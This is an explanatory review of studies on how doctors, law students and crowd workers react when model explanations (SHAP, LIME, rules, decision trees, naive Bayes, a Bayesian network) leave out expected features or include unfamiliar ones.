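# How domain experts judge model explanations that leave out expected features or include unfamiliar ones

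## What it means for an explanation to miss or add a feature

Hospitals, banks and security teams use machine-learning models that turn the facts of a case into a prediction, such as the chance that a patient will deteriorate overnight. Each piece of information a model can use is called a feature, such as a laboratory value, a word in a referral letter or a region of an X-ray. The most accurate models often combine features in ways that even specialists cannot follow, so researchers have built methods that explain individual predictions, usually by listing or highlighting the features that contributed to them.

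An expert can object to a model explanation because it omits a feature they expected or includes one they do not recognise as relevant. Most experiments with experts change both at once, so it is hard to establish how strongly experts react to each fault. To count the faults, someone must first specify what the explanation should have contained.

### Feature attributions and heatmaps

A feature attribution gives each feature a score for its contribution to one prediction. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines it as a list of numbers, one for each feature of the case. In many methods, a positive score means the feature raised the prediction and a negative score means the feature lowered it.

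SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from the model's average prediction, adds the features of the case one at a time, and records how much each one changes the prediction. Suppose the average predicted risk is 10%. Knowing only the patient's lactate (a blood marker that rises in severe illness) takes it to 20%, knowing only their age takes it to 12%, and knowing both takes it to 30%. Lactate then adds 10 points if it comes first and 18 if it comes second. SHAP averages over all possible orders, which gives lactate 14 points and age 6, and together they account for the full rise from 10% to 30%. With many features the exact calculation takes a great deal of computation, so software estimates it, sometimes by assuming that the features vary independently, which clinical measurements rarely do.

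LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), explains a prediction by making many altered copies of the case with parts removed and running the model on each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the most influence to the copies nearest the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In the paper's flu example, sneezing and headache count toward the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

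A heatmap is a feature attribution drawn over an image, with the influential regions coloured. Some methods make heatmaps by switching off parts of the model one at a time and measuring what each contributed.

These methods all give features scores, and somebody picks the cut-off that separates the features that matter from those that do not. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) makes the dependence on the cut-off explicit by counting a feature as shown only if its score reaches a threshold, then repeating the count at every possible threshold. Lowering the threshold never increases the number of missed features and never reduces the number of added ones. If a clinician notices that creatinine is missing from a top-five list, it may simply have ranked sixth.

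### Two standards for the same list

An explanation misses a feature if it leaves out one that belongs there by some stated standard, and adds a feature if it includes one that does not. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, call the corresponding scoring errors false negatives (a low score for an important feature) and false positives (a high score for an unimportant one).

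An explanation can be judged against what the model actually used or against what the expert already knows. Matching the first is called faithfulness, and matching the second is called alignment, or plausibility in much of the literature. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility slightly more loosely, as how convincing an explanation is to people, and warns against conflating it with faithfulness, because an explanation can have either without the other. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026) give an example from medical imaging in *Evaluating Explainability*. A flawed classifier separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information printed in the background of the image, and the heatmap highlights that text. The heatmap matches the outline of the tumour poorly, but it describes the classifier correctly.

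Faithfulness is the harder of the two to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test is indirect and relies on its own assumptions, and results can differ between tasks and models. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) say that the field has no consensus on what a correct attribution would be.

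One way around this is to explain a model simple enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten features for any review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of the features in use. They didn't report how often LIME added features the classifier hadn't used. If a classifier used four words and LIME listed ten, including those four, LIME would still get a perfect score.

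Yang and Kim studied added features by creating data in which they knew which features were irrelevant. They pasted objects such as dogs into 100,000 pictures of places and trained a model to name the place. Its accuracy was 94.0% with the objects and 95.5% without them, so the objects did not help it. An attribution that scores the dog above the scenery it covers has therefore added a feature. A viewer would probably accept an explanation that highlights the dog, but Yang and Kim note that an explanation can make sense to people and still be wrong.

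The usual test for ordinary models is deletion, which means replacing features with neutral values and checking whether the prediction changes. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys the mathematical definitions of explanation quality and sorts them into four families: robustness (similar cases get similar explanations), faithfulness, complexity, and homogeneity (quality is the same across groups of cases). Within faithfulness, it separates tests for false positives, or added features, from tests for false negatives, or missed features. The test for added features neutralises the highlighted features. If the prediction hardly changes, they were not important. The test for missed features keeps the highlighted features and neutralises the rest. If the prediction changes, the explanation left something out. The result depends heavily on the neutral value.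 For a lactate reading, a healthy person's value and the ward average could give different results. The test for added features is also fairly weak when applied to a whole list, since three strong features will change the prediction even when a fourth is irrelevant.

### Recall and precision

Call the set of features shown E and the set that belongs by the chosen standard F. Then

recall = |E ∩ F| / |F|

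precision = |E ∩ F| / |E|

where |F| is the number of features in F and E ∩ F is the set of features in both. Missed features lower recall and added features lower precision. Alquliti, Karafili and Kang (2025) use these formulas in *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics*, which deals with software that detects network attacks. Their F comes from public catalogues of attack and defence techniques, so what they measure is alignment with written domain knowledge. No security analyst rated anything.

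In an invented case, a clinician judging whether a patient will deteriorate expects to see age, lactate, blood pressure, breathing rate and creatinine (a marker of kidney function). The model uses lactate, blood pressure, breathing rate and whether the patient was transferred from another hospital, and the explanation shows exactly those four features. The table shows how this explanation scores against both standards, along with two others that someone might prefer to show.

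| Features shown | Recall, against model | Precision, against model | Recall, against clinician | Precision, against clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, blood pressure, breathing rate, transfer | 4/4 | 4/4 | 3/5 | 3/4 |
| The same without transfer | 3/4 | 3/3 | 3/5 | 3/3 |
| The clinician's own five | 3/4 | 3/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |

The explanation in the top row matches the model perfectly. Compared with what the clinician expected, it misses age and creatinine and adds transfer, but these differences accurately reflect a disagreement between the clinician and the model. Deleting transfer would remove the clinician's complaint about an added feature but hide something the model relies on. The clinician would have no complaint about the bottom row, but would wrongly believe that the model uses kidney function. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that a plausible but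 unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. This is a practical risk because doctors' trust has tended to rise when explanations match their expectations.

Researchers often combine recall and precision into their harmonic mean, F1, which doesn't distinguish missed features from added ones. For example, the top row scored against the clinician and the bottom row scored against the model both have an F1 of 2/3, but one has more missed features than added ones and the other has more added than missed.

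The expert's standard is also less fixed than a list of five suggests. Lago and colleagues point out that the reference for a mammogram could be the lesion alone or could include the surrounding tissue that radiologists also look at. A heatmap that colours this tissue adds features only if the reference is the lesion alone.

Missing and added features in an explanation are different from false negatives and false positives in diagnosis, where a false negative is a sick patient whom the model calls healthy. An explanation can miss a feature when the diagnosis is right or be complete when it is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues show an image model that mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. LIME highlighted the fretboard, which is a sensible reason for the wrong answer. Similarly, a model that catches 95% of sick patients may give explanations with high or low recall.

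### Four kinds of unfamiliar feature

An unfamiliar feature is one that the expert does not know, or does not know to be connected with the outcome. It usually counts as an added feature when the explanation is compared with the expert's list, but whether it belongs in the model depends on why it is unfamiliar.

An added feature may be an accident of the data. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a case in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the outcome in the data used to build and check the model. They also deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned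 snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The study had no comparison group, so some of that change could come from looking at the predictions twice. The students were also not experts on wolves, although it takes no expertise to recognize that snow is not part of the animal.

A feature can also stand in for something the expert knows well. Transfer from another hospital, for example, might reflect how ill the patient was before arrival. A clinician who rejects "transfer" might readily accept "too ill for the first hospital to manage", but would have good reason to worry about how the model will perform when transfer policy changes.

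An unfamiliar feature may also be a real risk factor that the expert's field has not yet recognised. In a single explanation, it looks the same as an accident of the data, and telling the two apart takes new patients or an experiment. When the factor is real, the expert's list of expected features is incomplete, and trimming the explanation to fit that list would hide a discovery.

Finally, the feature may be a technical measurement that the expert cannot interpret. Text models often represent words as word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers with no readable meaning. LIME avoids this problem by reporting on the presence or absence of words, or of patches in an image, whatever the model uses internally. This translation can lose a feature. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that if a model calls photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no selection of patches will reveal the tint.

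### Which error to guard against

A cautious designer who shows only features that are certain to be relevant will miss some, and one who shows every candidate will add some. A simple rule makes the trade-off visible. It is an illustration, with invented costs. Let p be the probability that a feature is relevant. Show the feature if

p × (cost of missing it) > (1 − p) × (cost of adding it wrongly)

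If wrongly adding a feature is twice as bad as missing a relevant one, an explanation should include the feature only when p, the probability that it is relevant, exceeds 2/3. If missing one is twice as bad, p only has to exceed 1/3. A feature with an even chance of being relevant is therefore left out in the first case and included in the second, on the same evidence. The value of p also depends on what "relevant" means. The model in the example certainly uses transfer, so p is 1 if "relevant" means that the model used the feature, and much lower if it means that the feature causes deterioration.

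Subhash and colleagues describe some users for whom added features are the worse error and others for whom missing features are. A patient who wants to lower their cardiac risk, or a loan applicant who wants to be approved, will act on the features listed, so added features do more harm because changing them may not change the outcome. A scientist studying a model of protein interactions can use domain knowledge to rule out added features, but cannot recover a line of research that the explanation never mentioned. The argument rests on examples and doesn't measure the harm from either error, but it does make a single preference shared by all experts seem unlikely. A clinician could be in either position, depending on whether they are about to treat a patient or are auditing the model.

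The rule also leaves out the mental effort of processing an explanation, called cognitive load, which researchers measure by ratings, time or eye movements. Subhash and colleagues define an explanation's complexity by this effort, but the formulas they collect mostly measure its size. For feature attributions, that means the number of important features or how evenly the scores are spread over them. Size is only a rough guide to effort, since a familiar laboratory value and an unexplained technical index each count as one feature. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took 140% longer on average with a structured graph of image regions than with ordinary heatmaps. If every feature shown also takes some effort to read, the threshold for including each one rises. With penalties of 1 for a miss, 2 for a wrong addition and 0.3 for reading, p has to exceed 2.3/3, or about 77%,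 instead of 67%.

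## Medical experts judging rules and decision trees learned from patient data

Doctors were judging models learned from patient data long before SHAP and LIME existed. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers often built models that a doctor could read on one page, such as a short list of if-then rules or a small decision tree. The model was its own explanation, so the explanation could not leave out a feature the model used or show one it didn't use. A doctor who found something missing or out of place was therefore objecting to the model itself, based on what the doctor already knew.

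### Familiar tests counted in the wrong direction

Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, wanted rules for spotting early dementia that doctors would agree to follow. They used records collected for an Alzheimer's disease registry, which held each patient's age, sex, years of education and answers to two common screening tests. The tests' tasks include giving the date, saying the months backward, and recalling a name and address heard a few minutes earlier. Doctors normally add up the errors and compare the total with a cut-off. Pazzani and colleagues suspected some questions mattered more than others and used a program called FOCL to find out which.

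FOCL builds rules from conditions. A condition is a feature with a value or a threshold, such as "fewer than two mistakes recalling the address". To describe normal patients, the program tries every condition and keeps the one that fits many normal patients and few impaired ones. It then adds the condition that best excludes the impaired patients who still fit, and repeats this until none do. It sets aside the normal patients who fit the finished rule and builds another rule for the rest. After doing the same for impaired patients, it picks the most useful rules, sometimes shortening them, and puts them in order. Users read the list from the top and stop at the first rule that fits the patient.

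The table shows two lists that FOCL learned. Italics mark the conditions that count in the opposite direction from the one medicine expects.

| Order | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| First | Normal if more than 5 years of education, *does not know the date* and *cannot name a nearby street* | Normal if more than 5 years of education and fewer than 2 mistakes recalling the address |
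| Second | Normal if *more than 2 repetitions needed to learn the address* and *older than 86* | Normal if more than 11 years of education and fewer than 2 errors saying the months backward |
| Third | Normal if more than 9 years of education and fewer than 2 mistakes recalling the address | Normal if more than 17 years of education |
| Otherwise | Impaired | Impaired |

The first list classifies a patient with six years of schooling who knows neither the date nor the name of a nearby street as normal. FOCL can arrive at a condition like this in two ways. Late in building a rule, it has few patients left to learn from, so a coincidence, a misdiagnosis or a lucky guess among them can look like a pattern. Often, several conditions also separate the patients about equally well, and FOCL does not favor the one that makes medical sense.

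FOCL also produced the second list, but with a monotonicity constraint. For each feature, someone specifies whether a higher value makes the disease more or less likely, and FOCL then considers only conditions consistent with that direction. More errors or greater age could count only toward impairment, and more education only toward being normal.

The constraint did not make the lists less accurate. Pazzani and colleagues randomly split the records 50 times into 210 patients for learning and 105 for testing. Average accuracy was 90.6% without the constraint and 90.7% with it. The unconstrained lists had an average of 4.65 conditions, 2.13 of which contradicted the constraint, and the constrained lists had 4.30. When the researchers reversed every constraint, so that, for example, greater age could count only as evidence of being normal, accuracy fell by only about 2.5 points, to 88.1%. Accuracy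 was therefore a poor guide to whether a list made medical sense.

To see whether doctors cared, the researchers made 16 lists of each kind from random subsets of 200 patients and printed each on its own sheet. Two neurologists rated all 32 in random order, scoring from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each list when screening patients. One had been involved in the project for about a year and knew that it aimed to produce comprehensible rules, while the other had no connection with it and did not know its aims.

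The neurologist on the project gave the unconstrained lists an average of 3.25 out of 10 and the constrained ones 5.56. The outside neurologist gave them 0.25 and 2.38. The outside neurologist's ratings are more useful because that neurologist had no stake in the result and still rated the constrained lists about two points higher. Both differences were statistically significant across 16 pairs of lists. These two neurologists would therefore probably prefer other constrained lists from the same program, but the tests don't show how many other neurologists would agree. The outside neurologist's average of 2.38 also indicates little willingness to use even the constrained lists.

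The neurologists' willingness ratings correlated more strongly with the number of wrong-way conditions than with the total number of conditions in the list. The absolute correlations were 0.43 versus 0.21 for the first neurologist and 0.62 versus 0.02 for the second. This is only weak evidence that length is unimportant, because all the lists were short and the two kinds differed in average length by less than 10%, so the neurologists never saw a long list next to a short one.

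*Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, 2001) later repeated the comparison on dementia screening and on a second problem, the risk of mental retardation (the paper's term for intellectual disability). The constrained rules were at least as accurate as the others, and the experts were on average more willing to use them.

The conditions the neurologists objected to used familiar features, so these results don't show that experts dislike unfamiliar ones. Any neurologist would expect a dementia test to include a question about the date. If the lists had named only their features, without saying how each one counted, the neurologists could not have seen the fault, and precision against the neurologist's own list of features would not have dropped. They could object because they already knew which way a wrong answer should count. They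 would have had no expected direction for a new blood marker, for example. The constraint doesn't help with such a feature either, because FOCL can use a feature both ways if nobody declares a direction for it.

The two kinds of list differed in their features as well as in direction. When the constraint stops FOCL from using "does not know the date" as a sign of being normal, FOCL can use a completely different feature instead. In the table, the first list uses six features and the second only three. The second list also classifies anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal, whatever they answered on the tests. This rule obeys the constraint but would bother many doctors. The outside neurologist may have given the constrained lists low ratings because they left out so much of the examination, but the researchers did not report asking why.

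Pazzani and colleagues accepted that a condition contradicting what experts expect might occasionally lead to a discovery, but their constraint would block such a condition no matter how strongly the data supported it. They planned to soften the constraint into a preference, similar to the penalties that later researchers used to keep a model close to expert knowledge.

### Physicians who found small trees too thin

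Complaints about missing features come mostly from work on decision trees. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and each result determines the next test, until the path ends in a diagnosis. Programs that learn trees usually prune them afterwards, cutting off branches that rest on unreliable evidence, because such branches tend to fail on new patients. The pruned tree can be very small. *Selected techniques for data mining in medicine* (Lavrač, 1999) shows a tree that predicts recovery from severe head injury from only two features: the number of abnormalities on a brain scan and a score for depth of coma.

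According to Lavrač, physicians often dislike pruned decision trees because the few remaining features describe the patient too poorly to support a reliable decision. She doesn't report how many physicians this is based on, and she gives no ratings. Her most detailed case comes second-hand from her colleague Ivan Bratko, who described a program that learned to diagnose rheumatic diseases early. A specialist called many of the program's trees unnatural, although the trees were measurably more accurate than medical experts in the same field. One comment was that the trees "didn't tell enough". The researchers explained that they had pruned the trees to improve accuracy, and encouraged the specialist to restore information from the parts they had cut. The specialist preferred the larger trees, even though they were less accurate.

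This is the clearest case in the early literature of an expert who noticed an omission and accepted lower accuracy to repair it, but it is an anecdote about one person. The specialist knew which trees were larger and had helped to make them, and people tend to like their own work. Lavrač does not say how much the change reduced accuracy.

Lavrač's group had a similar experience with if-then rules for the same diseases. Their data described each patient by 16 features from the medical history, such as age, joint pain and the duration of morning stiffness, and had eight possible diagnoses. One rule assigned a type of joint inflammation caused by crystals to men over 46 with psoriasis and more than three painful joints. An expert found many of the rules unnatural because they left out much of the information needed for a diagnosis. The group then asked a specialist which symptoms typically occur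 together, and added six such groupings to the data as new features. One grouping linked joint pain to morning stiffness, since arthritic pain typically comes with stiffness lasting more than an hour. The expert's satisfaction rose only slightly, which may mean that the rules had other faults besides ignoring known combinations of symptoms, but Lavrač gives no scores and does not say which features the expert still missed.

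These reactions led researchers in Ljubljana to try a different kind of explanation, based on a model called naive Bayes. Naive Bayes considers every feature of the patient and asks how far each one, taken alone, changes the probability of a diagnosis. For a diagnosis c and a feature value v, the weight of the feature is

weight = log₂ P(c | v) − log₂ P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of the diagnosis before anything is known about the patient and P(c | v) is its probability among patients with that feature value. The weight is in bits, and one bit doubles the probability. Suppose, in an invented case, that 12.5% of all patients have a certain joint disease. Among patients with long morning stiffness the figure is 25%, so stiffness gets a weight of +1. Swollen joints also raise it to 25% and get +1. Among patients of this patient's age it is only 6.25%, so age gets −1. The total is +1,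 which doubles 12.5% to 25%, before a final rescaling that makes the probabilities of all the diagnoses add up to 100%. The doctor sees the whole list, with the features for the diagnosis on one side and those against it on the other.

Naive Bayes adds up the evidence from each feature, which is correct only if the features are independent among patients with the same diagnosis. When stiffness and swelling reflect the same inflammation, naive Bayes counts that inflammation twice. An explanation can therefore show all the features and still give some of them misleading weights.

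Lavrač reports that physicians liked naive Bayes explanations because adding up the evidence for and against a diagnosis seemed close to how they worked themselves. An expert in sports injuries liked that the explanation used all the available features. This finding is usually credited to a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) write that medical experts in that study rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred the naive Bayes explanation, which gave a weight for every feature. Neither they nor Lavrač mention how many experts took part or how strong the preference was, so it is safest to treat the finding as a repeated observation whose size can't be judged from these accounts.

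A naive Bayes explanation differs from a pruned tree in more than the number of features. It gives each feature a weight, shows evidence against the diagnosis as well as for it, and does not send the doctor down a different branch when one feature changes. The last difference may matter a good deal, because Lavrač notes that a small change in the data often reorganises a whole tree and that this too lowers physicians' trust. To test omission fairly, researchers would have had to show physicians the same naive Bayes explanation with some of its features removed.

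Most of these reports come from one research community, and Lavrač says she chose her material mainly from two groups in Ljubljana. Tsumoto, working at a medical university in Tokyo, provides some outside support in *Extraction of Experts' Decision Process from Clinical Databases Using Rough Set Model*. He compared learned rules with the rules that experts use and found the learned ones too short. He also complained that another method, which builds networks of probabilities, produced rules that were too long. These observations concern length and are not direct evidence of what doctors prefer, but they suggest that clinicians' own reasoning has both a minimum and a maximum length.

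Alex Freitas reached a compatible conclusion in a 2013 position paper that reviewed other people's work. He compared several kinds of model and, according to Fürnkranz and colleagues, listed several drawbacks of using a model's size as the only measure of how interpretable it is. The paper makes a good case against assuming that experts want the smallest model, but it adds no evidence about what physicians do when a feature is missing.

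### Longer rules and lay raters

Fürnkranz and colleagues go further and claim that, other things being equal, a longer explanation can be more convincing than a shorter one. They study plausibility, which they define as how likely a user is to accept a model. They call agreement with existing knowledge justifiability and treat it as a prerequisite for acceptance.

Fürnkranz and colleagues start from the difference between telling a category apart from others and describing it. A trunk is enough to distinguish an elephant from all other animals, but a description would add that elephants are large, heavy and grey, with tusks and big ears. Learned rules can differ in the same way. One program learned that a mushroom is poisonous if it smells foul, a rule that covered 2,160 poisonous mushrooms in the data and no edible ones. A different method produced a rule with five conditions: a white veil,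 closely spaced gills, no bruising, a single ring and a silky stalk above the ring. It covered 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. The two rules are about equally useful, but Fürnkranz and colleagues find the longer one intuitively more convincing.

The researchers tested the intuition in five experiments with paid workers on a crowdsourcing website. The 390 participants, from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, gave 2,958 usable judgments at seven cents each. None took part as an expert. The researchers chose topics on which people could understand a rule but not reliably tell whether it was true, so that participants would have to rely on common sense. A doctor reading a rule about dementia can usually rely on medical knowledge instead.

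In the first experiment, each question showed a shorter and a longer rule for predicting the same thing. For example, one rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smells of anise, and the other if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, one ring and a brown spore print. The two rules usually applied to a similar number of cases and were about equally accurate. Workers rated which rule was more plausible on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. The table gives the correlation between the difference in length and the preference. It would be 1 if greater length always went with a stronger preference, −1 if it always went with a weaker one, and 0 if there were no relation.

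| Subject | Rule pairs | Judgments | Correlation with length | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.837 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |

Workers preferred longer rules for cities and mushrooms and had no clear preference for the other two subjects. They did not prefer shorter rules for any subject, which is evidence against the common assumption that people find simple rules more convincing. However, the evidence that they preferred longer rules is weaker than the p-values suggest. The analysis treated each judgment as independent, although the same worker could give several. The strongest result also rests on just ten pairs of mushroom rules, so a few unusually appealing long rules could have produced much of it.

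Some workers may also have misread the word "and". People often use it to combine groups, as in "she invited friends and colleagues", where a guest need only be one or the other. A worker who reads a rule this way will think each extra condition makes it apply to more cases. The second experiment therefore added screening questions in which one rule contained conditions that could not both be true, and only workers who noticed this could continue. The failure rate rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms, still statistically significant. The stricter screening probably removed careless workers too, so misreading "and" may not account for the whole change.

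### A missing feature or simply more evidence

A doctor may prefer a longer explanation because it includes a particular feature they expected, or because having more reasons makes them feel safer. An explanation would have to include creatinine to satisfy a doctor who expected it, but two other relevant laboratory values might work equally well for a doctor who wants more reasons. Researchers could distinguish these two motives by keeping the number of features fixed and replacing an expected feature with another relevant one. None of the studies above did this with experts.

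The rheumatology specialist comes closest to wanting something specific that the tree left out, because the specialist was asked to restore what was missing. But the specialist could restore only parts that the program had grown and then pruned, and the larger trees contained more evidence of every kind. The specialist may therefore have wanted more evidence in general. A preference for naive Bayes is also ambiguous, because it shows all the features at once and would satisfy either wish.

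A more informative technique from the same Ljubljana tradition comes from Dragan Gamberger and Lavrač, who in 2003 left a learned rule unchanged and listed beside it other features that also differed between patients with and without the disease. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that medical experts found the rules more plausible with these supporting factors. The program chose the factors by their statistics, not from a list of what the experts expected, which supports the idea that experts like additional evidence. This is not conclusive, because a feature that differs strongly between sick and healthy patients will often be one that a doctor expects to see. The method could also easily mislead a doctor into thinking that the prediction depends on the supporting factors, which are additions that the rule does not use.

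The crowdsourced results point the same way, but they come from lay people. Someone with no particular expectations about mushrooms would not notice that a rule leaves out the gills. If such people still prefer longer rules, length must have some appeal that does not depend on noticing an omission. Doctors may still care about omissions, because they know which features to expect.

In a further experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues asked workers how relevant individual features and conditions were, and compared the answers with the earlier preferences. For cities, preference for a rule correlated at 0.29 with the average relevance of its conditions and at 0.31 with the relevance of its most relevant condition. For mushrooms, where workers rated the features themselves, the correlation was 0.27 with the most relevant feature and −0.11 with the average. One convincing feature seems to have been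 enough to make workers favor a rule, even when its other features were weaker. A longer rule is more likely to include such a feature, and this alone could create a preference for length. If so, a short explanation containing the right feature might appeal just as much.

The workers treated more listed reasons or a higher percentage as more evidence, but gave little weight to how many cases supported a rule. When the researchers showed how often each film rule was right and how many films it applied to, the workers' preferences correlated with how often the rule was right (0.24) but not with the number of films (−0.08). In one pair, one rule was right for 52% of 995 films and the other for 53% of 55 films. The second percentage is far less certain, but the workers as a group gave no weight to the larger number of films.

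Extra features can also make a rule less convincing. In earlier research by Paulheim, people gave high ratings to the rule that a city has a high quality of living if it has hosted the summer Olympics. They gave low ratings to the rule that a city has a high quality of living if at least 18 bands and more than one airline were founded there in 2000, although both rules separated cities well in the data. People also tended to trust rules whose conditions belonged together. They accepted "European capital of culture" alongside a large number of book publishers but found it less plausible alongside a large number of airlines. This is the closest the early work came to testing unfamiliar features, since these features were easy to understand but their connection with quality of living was not obvious. The raters again were not chosen as experts, and the rules differed in too many ways to show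 how much of the low rating came from the odd feature.

Fürnkranz and colleagues also tried to measure familiarity, using the number and importance of links to a condition's Wikipedia article as a stand-in for how well known it was. They found no clear relation between this measure and plausibility. The test was weak, because a particular worker may never have heard of the subject of a much-linked article.

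Prior knowledge may determine whether additional features help or hinder understanding. In a 2011 study that Fürnkranz and colleagues describe, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare models of different sizes, some about labour relations and others about prescribing contact lenses. The researchers expected the students to know about labour relations but not about prescribing lenses. The students found the larger models more comprehensible for labour relations and the smaller ones more comprehensible for contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that extra steps and features help people who can connect them with something they know, and burden people who can't. That would fit the physicians who wanted fuller trees in their own specialty, although the two subjects in the study differed in more than familiarity.

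## Clinicians comparing an explanation with their own list of factors

No published experiment appears to have varied missed and added features separately with clinicians, but one did something similar with law students.

### Expected and prohibited features in a bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, studied a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. They first asked 47 law students which of the 37 features in a set of bail records were relevant and which a model should leave out. The students most often chose past jail terms and past failures to appear in court as relevant, and race and gender as features to leave out. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored past jail terms and failures to appear.

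The model was a short set of if-then rules, so students could judge it directly. The researchers also generated three explanations, each another set of rules that imitated the model. Each explanation made the same prediction as the model in 97% to 99% of test cases, although it showed different features. This is possible because some features are correlated. If two features always have the same value, an explanation can use the acceptable one and still match every prediction of a model that uses the other.

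In the main test, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the three explanations, chosen at random. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. The table gives the share who said yes.

| | Race and gender shown | Race and gender not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Jail terms and missed court dates shown | 10% | 88% |
| Jail terms and missed court dates not shown | 9.1% (the model's own rules) | 70% |

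Showing race and gender lowered trust by 78 percentage points when the expected features were present and by 61 when they were absent. Leaving out the expected features lowered it by 18 points when race and gender were absent and by about 1 when they were present. Only about ten students saw each version, so the 18-point drop amounts to roughly two students and could be chance. The effect of race and gender is much too large to be chance, and the students' written reasons mostly concerned those two features.

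This result is little help in understanding how experts judge unfamiliar features. The students knew what race and gender were and did not want a court to use them. A clinician may be puzzled by an unknown blood marker but has no comparable reason to forbid its use. The most trusted explanation also seriously misrepresented the model, because it showed two features the model did not use and left out two that it did, yet students who compared it with their own list had no reason to object.

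In an experiment on song recommendations, described in the review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), researchers varied how correct each explanation was and how many of the real causes it included. People least preferred explanations that were correct but incomplete, and they asked for clarification more often when given them. Explanations that were complete but partly incorrect helped people understand the recommender better, but reduced their trust in it. An explanation can also be incorrect because it gives the right features the wrong weights, so this result is not specifically about added features. The participants were also judging songs, and few people have a professional checklist for that.

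### How the Bayesian network's explanation picks its factors

*An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) compared a model's explanation with clinicians' own checklist of factors. The model was a Bayesian network, which links variables by arrows and gives the probability of each variable for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. When a doctor enters findings about a patient, the network updates the probability of everything the doctor has not observed. This network predicted whether a badly injured patient had coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot, from what staff could learn in the first ten minutes of hospital care. It was a hybrid network, which combines categories, such as whether a bone is broken, with continuous measurements.

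To explain a prediction, the program removes one finding at a time, recalculates the risk and measures how far it has moved. If the risk is p with the finding and q without it, the measure is the Hellinger distance:

distance = √( [ (√p − √q)² + (√(1−p) − √(1−q))² ] / 2 )

The distance runs from 0 to 1. It gives more weight to a change from 90% to 91% than to one from 50% to 51%, because a probability close to 0% or 100% is nearly a certainty.

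The program then finds the risk halfway between the patient's predicted risk and the average patient's. Its initial cut-off is the distance from the predicted risk to this halfway point. If fewer than half of the findings reach that cut-off, the program lowers it in steps until at least half do. In an example from Kyrimi and colleagues, the average risk is 9.7% and six findings together raise it to 20%. The halfway point is just under 15%, which gives a cut-off of 0.048.

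| Finding removed | Risk without it | Distance | In the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 0.009 | No |
| 2 | 15% | 0.047 | No |
| 3 | 27% | 0.058 | Yes, as evidence against |
| 4 | 11% | 0.089 | Yes, as evidence for |
| 5 | 21% | 0.009 | No |
| 6 | 26% | 0.050 | Yes, as evidence against |

Three of the six findings pass, so the program stops there. Finding 2 falls just short, even though removing it lowers the risk by five points. A doctor who considered it important would reasonably think the explanation had left out a feature.

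A finding counts as supporting the prediction if removing it moves the risk in the same direction as removing all the findings would. In one real case, the supporting findings were large amounts of fluid given before arrival, a low consciousness score, blood in the chest and a high-energy injury. The findings against the prediction included normal lactate and the absence of a long bone fracture. This list of findings is the first level of the explanation. The second level adds the conditions through which the findings affect the risk, which nobody has measured directly. In this case, they were the severity of tissue injury and the supply of oxygen to the tissues. The third level shows how each finding affects each of those conditions.

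Removing findings one at a time can miss features that the model relies on. Suppose either of two findings is enough to make a diagnosis certain, and the patient has both. Removing one changes nothing because the other remains, so both get a distance of zero. Kyrimi and colleagues accepted this risk because testing every combination of findings would take too long in an emergency.

### A score that counts only missed factors

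Sixteen clinicians each worked through ten cases. Before seeing the model's output, they gave their impression of the patient's risk of coagulopathy, ranked the available information from most to least important, and said what they would do next. They answered the same questions again after seeing the model's prediction, which came with an explanation in half the cases.

Kyrimi and colleagues took the factors a clinician had named and calculated the percentage that also appeared in the explanation, which is a measure of recall. They counted 50% to 74% as "similar" and 75% or more as "very similar". In 71% of the 160 answers, the explanation included at least 50% of the clinician's factors.

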